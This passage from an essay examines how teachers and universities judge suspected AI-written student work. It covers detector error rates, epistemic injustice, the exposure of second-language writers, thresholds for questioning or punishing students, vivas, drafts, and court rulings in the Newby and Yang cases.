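Writing more plainly to avoid suspicion may not work. Plain words could reassure a teacher who suspects fancy ones, but older detectors tended to flag plain prose. Some students use "humaniser" programs, which rewrite a text to get it past detectors, but an honest student who does this ends up with an essay that a machine has rewritten. Disguising her style also makes her work less consistent if she writes naturally in class and clumsily at home, or the reverse. A fair reader then has a less reliable record to compare her work with,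 and her next good essay will look more out of place.

### Is it testimonial injustice?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as their race, sex or class. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury will not believe a Black defendant's true account. Fricker argues that the jury wrongs him as someone who knows things, in addition to any harm the verdict does him.

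Putting your name on a text tells readers that you wrote it, so doubts about authorship can count as doubts about testimony. Wheatley's case then fits Fricker's account almost perfectly, since readers in London rejected her claim because of her race. Thompson's attack on Douglass fits fairly well, although Thompson was also relying on his memory of Douglass and defending a slaveholder.

Most of the recent cases fit Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice less well, because the accounts contain no sign of identity prejudice. Drost's professor, for example, judged by the level of the course. Fricker doesn't count a hearer's innocent mistake as testimonial injustice, or a reliable generalisation as prejudice. A teacher who correctly believes that many students hand in AI text, and wrongly disbelieves one who didn't, may do serious harm without committing testimonial injustice.

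It would be different if the teacher believed one student's denial and dismissed the same denial from another because of an accent or a surname. This probably happens in some accusations. Black teenagers reported false accusations much more often than White ones in the American survey discussed earlier, but readers in the experiment with freelancers' names suspected Black and White men at about the same rate. A single case seldom contains enough evidence of the accuser's reasons to tell whether this happened.

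Fricker also discusses people whose word nobody seeks. Quarterman and Drost sound like examples, since they heard about their punishments before anyone had asked them a question, but her account again requires that prejudice be the reason nobody asked. If a teacher doesn't talk to any flagged student before punishing them, a simpler complaint is that the procedure is unfair.

A later argument by the philosopher José Medina may suit the detector cases better. Medina holds that credibility is comparative, so giving one party too much can wrong another. Sahib's professor wrote to him, "Every tool I tried produced the same result", and added, "You know what you are doing." The professor seems to have treated the detectors as independent evidence, which they aren't, and Sahib's denial counted for little beside them. It matters which diagnosis is right, because better detectors won't fix a teacher's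 prejudice, while a teacher who trusts software too much needs to learn its error rates.

### Who is more exposed

Honest work by second-language and self-taught writers is more likely to look suspicious to a reader, and these writers often have fewer means of answering an accusation.

Take an invented case. An accountant from São Paulo starts a master's degree in English after ten years in her profession. Her ideas are those of an experienced accountant, and her first supervised test has missing articles and short, cautious sentences. Then she hands in an essay that she has worked on for three weeks and a colleague has corrected. The teacher sees sophisticated argument, clean English and a poor test. All her earlier evidence of ability is in Portuguese, and the teacher can't read it. (Some detectors have also been harder on writers like her, though the best current ones seem to have largely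 improved.)

A writer's skills can be uneven, but people tend to expect them to be at a similar level. A reader who sees halting grammar may take it for a sign of simple thinking. When the grammar improves, the reader suddenly sees the thinking behind it and may suspect that someone else supplied both the grammar and the ideas.

Self-taught people have a different gap in their records. Douglass learned to read in secret and then educated himself on newspapers and other people's books, so his progress left no marks or certificates. Drost had an expert's paper trail, including a video, but someone who has read history every night for fifteen years before enrolling in a first course may know as much about the subject and have no documents to show it.

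Writers who had legitimate help can sound guilty when they answer honestly. Mingay points out that authors who publish in a second language may depend on editorial tools, and that a student may use them as an agreed adjustment for a language disability. These writers have to say yes if someone asks, "Did you have any help with this?" A nervous student may say no, meaning that she wrote it herself, and then look like a liar when the editing is discovered. Where the rules forbid the help, as they did for the art student who translated with DeepL, a student may break them without knowing it, but that doesn't mean someone else wrote the essay.

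Emily had a barrister. Quarterman's father is a lawyer and his mother also has a background in law, and he thinks he would have been in serious trouble without his family. He worries about international and first-generation students, who may not know that they can challenge an accusation, or how.

Gorichanaz cites research in which speaking English as a learned language was a risk factor for contract cheating, as was dissatisfaction with the teaching. So suspicion of second-language writers as a group isn't always groundless, but the honest ones have to overcome a doubt that other people's conduct created.

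### The harm of leaving misuse alone

Honest students are also harmed when nobody acts. In Serrano's economics class at Brown, a student who worked alone and scored 85 on the midterm would have beaten the average of every earlier class he taught, but fallen 11 points below the average of this one. If Serrano is right that other students used AI, their answers would have lowered that student's grade under any grading that depends on rank. Teachers and employers may also give less weight to good written work in general, as employers on Freelancer did even with letters written without the site's tool.

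Misuse that goes unpunished may spread. Gorichanaz reviews studies suggesting that students who believe cheating is common are more likely to cheat. In some studies, more than 40 percent of instructors had ignored cheating they detected. They said that evidence was hard to gather, the process took too long, or they feared retaliation. Those who had bad experiences with the disciplinary process were more likely to ignore cheating. A school that mishandles accusations may therefore end up with fewer justified ones.

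AI submissions to publishers directly harm writers. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and the editor, Neil Clarke, had to close submissions for a time, which shut out honest authors too. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, told its members that an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive, and that authors and publishers can lose their readers' trust when AI work goes undetected.

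Davalos and Yin ran two detectors on 500 application essays sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the detectors wrongly flagged 1 to 2 percent. On 305 essays from the summer of 2023, the same detectors flagged about 9 percent, or roughly 27. If the error rate stayed the same, they wrongly flagged roughly three to six of those applicants and correctly flagged more than 20.

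If the university had rejected all 27 flagged applicants, it would have wronged three to six people. If it had ignored the flags, more than 20 applicants would have competed using essays that a machine had largely written, though some may have broken no rule. Honest applicants as a group would probably gain from rejecting all 27, because those places would go to others. But a wrongly flagged applicant gets a reputation for dishonesty as well as losing a place, whereas an honest applicant who narrowly misses out because of someone else's AI essay loses only the place and never finds out why.

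Clarke has found a way to avoid the second harm. He told NPR that whatever an editor suspects, "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." He doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, though he thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. A magazine can reject work without accusing the writer because it doesn't have to publish anyone. But a teacher has to mark the essay, and an unexplained low mark for suspected AI use punishes the student without giving them an accusation to answer.

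## When does a mismatch justify asking, investigating or punishing?

A teacher who doubts an essay can ask the student about it privately, ask to see drafts, hold an oral examination on it (a viva in British universities), or refer the case to a disciplinary panel, which can impose a penalty. Each response usually burdens an honest student more than the one before, so it should require better evidence.

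A short calculation shows how much better. Let p be the probability that a student broke the rules, F the harm of punishing an honest student, and M the harm of letting a rule-breaker go. Punishing does an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing does an expected harm of p × M. Punishment is therefore the less harmful choice only if:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false punishment is nine times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 90 percent. The formula also works for a private question, with F as the harm of asking an honest student. If asking an honest student is a twentieth as bad as missing a real case, the threshold is about 5 percent. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the 29 percent chance estimated earlier for the essay marked 80, at a base rate of 10 percent, is easily high enough to justify a question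 and far too low to justify a penalty.

| Response | Evidence that can justify it | Cost to an honest student |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | The mismatch alone | A few awkward minutes |
| Request for notes and drafts | A mismatch that the student's answer doesn't explain | Time, and worry if nothing survives |
| Viva or supervised writing | Several signs with different causes, or one specific discrepancy | Days of anxiety, and the risk of performing badly |
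| Formal charge | Evidence about what the student did, which their explanation doesn't answer | Weeks of uncertainty |
| Penalty | A panel's reasoned finding, after the student has seen and answered the evidence | Marks, a record, sometimes a degree or a visa |

Some universities already separate these steps. The University of Manchester's *Contract Cheating Toolkit*, written for staff who suspect that a student has paid someone for an essay, includes principles from TEQSA, the Australian regulator. One or two warning signs are a reason to investigate but not enough to establish cheating. Staff who have a reasonable suspicion but no direct evidence can hold a viva, in which the student has to show that they did the reading and preparation, wrote the work and understand it. If the examiners are satisfied, they mark the essay as usual. If they still have doubts, the case goes to a disciplinary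 panel, which can't include the examiner and is the only body that can impose a penalty.

A post on a Newcastle University blog argues that a detector's flag alone should not trigger an investigation. It borrows the American legal doctrine of the "fruit of the poisoned tree", which excludes evidence obtained from a tainted source. That seems too strict, because an unreliable flag can lead to good evidence, such as a chatbot conversation that the student shows the teacher. The post is more convincing when it warns that investigators who have seen a high score may take every hesitation as a sign of guilt. An interviewer who hasn't seen the score would be less prone to this. Also, if detectors flag one group of honest students more often, that group sits more vivas and has more chances to fail one.

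### What makes a mismatch stronger

A mismatch is much stronger evidence when it includes a detail that honest writers hardly ever produce. Manchester's examples include instructions in square brackets that the student was supposed to replace, a string of digits that looks like an essay company's order number, and a personal reflection in which the writer has the wrong gender. The equivalent for AI is a leftover prompt, or a technical term that the student uses correctly in the essay but can't explain afterwards.

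Invented references are probably the most common detail of this kind, since chatbots sometimes cite works that don't exist. But people also make mistakes with references that are easy to confuse with invented ones. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes a case in which a university treated a postgraduate's fake references as a strong sign of AI. The student said they had recorded the references wrongly because they had used so many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university upheld the charge without explaining why it was not persuaded. It agreed to reconsider the case after the OIA raised concerns.

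A wrong year or a misspelt author's name in a citation is a weak sign of AI use, because honest students often make those mistakes. It is a much stronger sign if the cited paper is in no library catalogue. Even then, the student may have written the essay and asked a chatbot only for the bibliography, which could break a rule but is a different offence from handing in an essay the chatbot wrote.

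Repeated signs also strengthen the evidence, unless they have the same innocent cause. An autistic student told the OIA that detection software had flagged an earlier essay, and that the university had accepted it as the student's own work. The second flag may also have come from the student's writing style.

A mismatch is stronger evidence when the reader can compare the text with a lot of the writer's earlier work, in a similar genre and written under similar conditions, though Manchester is sceptical about software that builds such a baseline automatically. One student's work is usually too small a sample to be very informative, and if a student has bought essays from the start, the baseline consists of bought essays. The evidence is weakest when the reader has a single text by someone they don't know and judges it by what such people usually write. Bryan Drost's professor was in that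 position when he reported a paper as too sophisticated for a beginner.

### Why ask the writer?

Schnell starts from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator can get new information by asking another question, while a detector has only the finished text.

Schnell expresses this with the same formula that limits detectors, except that the interrogator now chooses a questioning strategy, π. Each strategy leads to one range of likely conversations with a human and another with a machine, and TV(π) is the distance between them:

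smallest average error = ½ × (1 − TV(π))

The best strategy maximizes TV(π). A fixed list of questions is one possible strategy, so allowing the interviewer to adapt the questions can't make the best interview less informative, and may make it much more informative.

The formula also applies to distinguishing a student who wrote an essay from one who didn't. Suppose the text doesn't help, so the error is 50 percent, and the teacher asks why the essay uses a particular example. If 80 percent of students who wrote their essays can give a specific reason and 30 percent of the others can, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.5 and the error drops to 25 percent. These numbers are invented. A good follow-up question, such as which examples the student rejected, could reduce the error further.

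Preparation can undo some of this improvement. A student who has reread the chatbot's essay and practised likely questions might find a specific reason 60 percent of the time, which would bring the error back up to 40 percent. This favours asking early and informally, and having the student do something new with the argument, such as applying it to a case the essay doesn't mention.

Schnell also points out that a teacher may want to know whether the student understands the argument and can extend it, and may not need to know who wrote the text. A conversation tests that understanding much more directly than it tests authorship.

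### What a bad viva shows

If a student can't explain their essay, that is good evidence of weak understanding but much less certain evidence of AI use. They may have written every sentence alone, combining half-understood points from a textbook. Being able to explain the essay doesn't rule out AI use either, since a student may use a chatbot and then study its answer until they can defend every line.

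A poor viva is even less certain evidence when it takes place long after submission. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who had a viva after Turnitin flagged their coursework. The examiners decided that the student hadn't shown a good understanding, and the university gave the work zero. The student said they had forgotten much of it because so much time had passed since submission. The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva, had never asked the student how they had done the work, and had based its decision on the viva alone.

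Neither the OIA nor Schnell gives error rates for vivas, so a panel that relies on one has to guess how strong the evidence is. Suppose 70 percent of students who handed in a chatbot's essay fail the viva, and 20 percent of honest students do. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, about the same as the 25-point gap. If the viva takes place two months later in the student's second language, perhaps 40 percent of honest students would fail, and the ratio would drop to 1.75. Schnell lists time pressure, verbal fluency and unfamiliarity with the format among the factors that can affect the result.

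Some students can't take part in a viva on equal terms. The autistic student whose essays were flagged twice also had anxiety and depression, had recently lost someone close to them, and didn't feel able to attend the panel. A university could send such a student the topics in advance, let them bring the essay and their notes, or accept written answers. These changes would make the viva fairer to anxious students but also easier for someone who used AI, so examiners should treat a pass under these conditions as less conclusive too.

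A viva can sometimes settle whether a student used AI. One student told the examiners that they had used it to help write a dissertation, although they hadn't declared this on the submission form. The student received zero, and the OIA didn't uphold their complaint. The admission was evidence of AI use that the text alone could not have provided.

But an admission is reliable evidence only if it is recorded accurately. In another case, a university said that an international student had admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase. When the OIA read the transcript, it found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms, because English was not their first language. Without a transcript, the panel's account would probably have gone uncorrected.

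The same case shows that a suspicion of outside help can be correct while AI use remains unproven. The university also accused the student of collusion because an external tutor had contributed more than the proofreading policy allowed. The OIA accepted the collusion finding but not the AI finding, because the university hadn't shown what evidence supported the claim of AI use.

### Drafts, logs and supervised writing

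Notes and drafts are a better guide to how someone worked than that person's memory. The OIA's *Casework note* advises universities to ask for them explicitly. If staff rely on metadata (the record of dates, authors and editing time stored in a file), they should tell the student what they think it shows and let the student reply. In the synonyms case, the university was supposed to ask for notes and earlier versions under its own procedure, but it didn't consider any.

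A detailed draft history is strong evidence in a student's favor because it is tedious to fake. It might contain an abandoned introduction, a paragraph that moved twice and a source that proved useless. The lack of a history is weak evidence against anyone, since many honest people write on paper or in a program that keeps only the latest version.

A keystroke log shows that someone typed the words, but not where the words came from, since a student can retype a chatbot's answer. The log may also look suspicious for innocent reasons. Whole paragraphs appear at once when a student with a disability dictates, or when a second-language writer drafts in Portuguese and pastes in their own translation. Schnell likewise says that a valid cryptographic signature on a record of how a document was made doesn't prove that the record is true or complete.

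At the end of his essay on detection, Schnell says that GPT-5.6 Pro suggested early structures and titles and drafted some passages, and that he rewrote most sections himself. No detector could reconstruct that process from the final wording, but readers can know about it because he kept track of it and disclosed it.

If a student writes well on the same topic in a quiet, supervised room, the disputed essay becomes much less surprising, as Minou Drouet's poems did when she wrote one for her judges. A poor result is harder to interpret, because ordinary students often do worse under supervision. Whoever compares the two texts should expect a lower mark and look instead for habits of style and an understanding of the subject. Supervised writing is hardest on students who freeze in exams, and their supervised average may have been low for the same reason.

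### The essay marked 80, step by step

So far, the only evidence the teacher has about the student who averages 55 is the mismatch. Drost, writing for ISTE+ASCD, suggests telling the student that the work felt different from earlier pieces and asking how they approached it. Suppose she says that she chose the topic because her grandmother lived through the events, spent three weeks on it, and had a friend read it. A student who had used a chatbot could say the same, so the answer alone is weak evidence, but it gives the teacher details to check.

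She then produces photographs of library pages and two earlier drafts, the first of which argues the opposite. The drafts help a great deal because they explain how the essay became good. The teacher should mark it 80 and tell her so. Holding a viva just in case would be a mistake, since even an honest student might do badly in one.

Suppose instead that she has no drafts and that one of her references doesn't exist. The missing drafts change little, but the invented reference matters more, because a better mood or a better topic wouldn't explain it. Together with the mismatch, it justifies a viva.

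In the viva she explains the argument well, and then says that a chatbot suggested the structure and some of the sources. Whether she broke a rule depends on what the course allowed. The evidence would support a charge of undeclared help but not one of handing in AI-generated text, because nothing has shown that a chatbot wrote the essay.

If she denies using AI and can't explain the argument, the panel's evidence is the gap between her exam results and the text, the invented reference and the failed viva. The panel shouldn't treat the gap and the viva as independent signs, because someone who does badly in written exams may also do badly in oral ones. Much of the case therefore depends on the reference. The panel should ask her where it came from, and give its reasons if it doesn't believe her answer.

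### How sure does a panel have to be?

The OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, so the student doesn't have to prove that they wrote the essay. The university must show that misconduct is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probability. In the formula above, this is the 50 percent threshold, which is right only if punishing an honest student and missing a dishonest one are equally bad.

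The principles that Manchester takes from TEQSA's guide are less consistent. They tell investigators to use the balance of probability rather than the stricter criminal standard. But they also call for "clear and convincing" evidence and say that the breach should be "highly probable". A panel that is 60 percent sure would meet the first standard and fail the second. If it punished everyone it was 60 percent sure about, four in ten of them would be honest.

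One compromise is to use the same standard of proof for every finding, but to base the penalty on the strength of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the offence. The OIA doesn't go that far, but it expects panels to explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. It also approves of universities that respond to a minor or first offence by teaching the student the rules. A wrong finding does less harm if the student only has to take an hour's instruction, although a record of it can make the next accusation more dangerous.

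The OIA's other requirements are mostly about letting the student respond. The university should tell the student in writing what it suspects and why, and supply all the evidence, including any detector report. It may compare the essay with the student's earlier work, but it must say which pieces it is using so that the student can explain what they did differently. It should also consider whether its assumptions are biased against the style of disabled or second-language writers.

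The university had compared the autistic student's disputed essay with other examples of the student's work without sharing all of this evidence. The OIA upheld the complaint partly for that reason, and when the university reconsidered the case, it decided there had been no misconduct.

These summaries can't show how often universities get it wrong. The OIA's *Annual Report 2025* records 4,234 complaints that year, of which about 5 percent, or roughly 210, concerned academic discipline of any kind. The OIA says that the number of complaints about AI remains low, and that students who receive a light penalty may not bother to complain.

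### The Adelphi ruling

In January 2026 a New York court annulled a finding of AI use against Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University. He had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme, and his professor gave it zero after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100 percent. Newsday reports that the accusation described the essay as "too advanced" for a first-year student.

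In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), decided by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, the professor met Newby and reported that Newby denied using AI but said he had used Grammarly. Newby said the professor asked whether he had used Grammarly to write the essay, and that he answered no. As with the student who looked up synonyms, people later gave different accounts of the answer to a question about an ordinary writing tool.

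The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The same officer denied Newby's appeal.

Justice Randy Sue Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation and left the finding without a valid basis. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser that its code of conduct promised. The officer had ignored the results of two other detectors, run by Newby's parents, which rated the essay as human-written. The person who made the original decision also handled the appeal, so it was not a real appeal. The judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

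The judgment in Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi University contains no finding that he had not used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports one. A New York court can't retry a private university's disciplinary case. It decides only whether the university acted without a sound basis or broke its own rules. The judge also didn't endorse the AI detectors the parents used, which are weak evidence, like most free ones. The university's officer had to consider their results but could have given them little weight.

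Newby won, but his mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. Although the penalty was only a workshop, the family feared that a second accusation could lead to expulsion. After the ruling, Adelphi said that it was evaluating the decision.

The same kind of review can favour the university. In April 2026 another judge upheld a nursing student's dismissal in a case about exams that didn't involve AI (*Fisher v New York Univ*, New York Supreme Court, 2026). The university had computer logs showing a pattern of cheating, and said the student had admitted taking an exam for someone else. This was evidence about what the student did, and the university had followed its procedures.

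### The Minnesota expulsion

In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour exam that allowed class materials but no AI. The graders thought his answers didn't fit his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. They also entered the questions into ChatGPT and found near-identical examples and phrasing in its answers, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Yang denied using AI and sent a 35-page reply.

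After a hearing in November 2024, a University of Minnesota panel voted 5–0 that Haishan Yang had used AI, and expelled him. The vice provost upheld the decision in January 2025. These details are in *Haishan Yang vs. University of Minnesota* (2025), a Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings order dismissing Yang's separate complaint about how his data was handled. Expulsion also ended his legal status as an international student.

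The Minnesota Court of Appeals affirmed Yang's expulsion on 2 February 2026. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel did not rely on AI-detection software. It credited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The court concluded that this was substantial evidence, and that Yang had received months of notice and a full hearing, with an advocate who could question witnesses.

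The case against Yang was stronger than the case against Newby because it combined several kinds of comparison with a specific resemblance to ChatGPT's answers, but parts of it were weak. The tests of human readers give little reason to trust a grader's ability to recognize AI prose unless that grader has a record of being right. Yang also already had a doctorate in economics, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*, which makes ideas from outside the course less surprising.

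The resemblance to ChatGPT is weaker evidence if honest answers to the same question would often look similar. Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel "does not create new evidence". New answers might have helped to show whether the match was unusual, but Yang could have prepared such a comparison in the months before the hearing.

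TechSpot reports that a homework assignment Yang handed in a year before the exam contained the instruction "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". Yang said that he had used AI only to check his English, and he received a warning. The leftover prompt is strong evidence that he used AI in that homework. It makes AI use in the exam more likely, but it doesn't show that he used it there.

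Yang also sued university staff in federal court, which dismissed the case without prejudice in October 2025, so he may be able to bring it again. Some of his other suits were still open in February 2026. The appeal judges, like the judge in Newby's case, reviewed a university's decision and didn't investigate the exam themselves. Their ruling means that a panel could reasonably reach this conclusion, but the panel could still have been wrong.

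### When there is nobody to ask

All these safeguards work only if someone can question the writer. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts can't do this, and doesn't know whose earlier work to compare them with. Manchester notes that checking an essay against a student's past work therefore conflicts with blind marking. The examiner can still pass the script to an administrator who knows the candidate's name, and leave the questioning to them.

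A competition judge or a reviewer of anonymous papers may have no such route. They can still judge the text and check whether its references exist and its quotations are real. An invented reference is a fault in the work, so a reviewer can reject a paper for it without deciding whether AI was involved. But a reviewer who rejects a paper because it seems too fluent for its unknown author is relying on the mismatch where it is weakest as evidence. Neil Clarke rejects suspect submissions to his magazine without accusing the writer. This limits the damage, but a writer he wrongly suspects still loses the sale and can't correct him.

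### Removing the need to guess

Some people think schools should stop trying to infer who wrote an essay and instead set work where authorship matters less. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) wants British universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until they have been independently validated. Aformeziem also wants universities to pay for staff to redesign assessment, so that less depends on essays in which AI use and legitimate help look alike. Lucky Atamhenwan drew a similar conclusion from his test of Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education. TEQSA's resources on generative AI cover both assessment reform and academic integrity.

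One option is to give every student a short, marked viva on their essay. Nobody is then under suspicion, and no group sits more vivas than another. A student who used a chatbot and understands the result does well, which is acceptable if the course is meant to teach understanding. But vivas of fifteen minutes each for 200 students take 50 hours, and Manchester considers them impractical for every assignment on every course.

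An easier option is to collect notes, outlines and drafts as the work proceeds, as Drost recommends, and to ask students who may use AI which of its suggestions they kept. The teacher then has a baseline, and an honest student has a record before anyone doubts them. A determined student can have a chatbot produce the outline and drafts too, so this practice is more useful for teaching than for preventing cheating.

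Moving all assessment into supervised exams would make it much more certain who wrote the work, but it would penalise students who write well slowly or freeze under pressure. It would also stop testing whether students can improve an argument through weeks of research. A course could keep the long essay and add a supervised task on the same material that carries enough marks to matter. If a student who averages 55 then handed in an essay worth 80, the teacher could comment on it without having to decide from the gap alone whether she wrote it.
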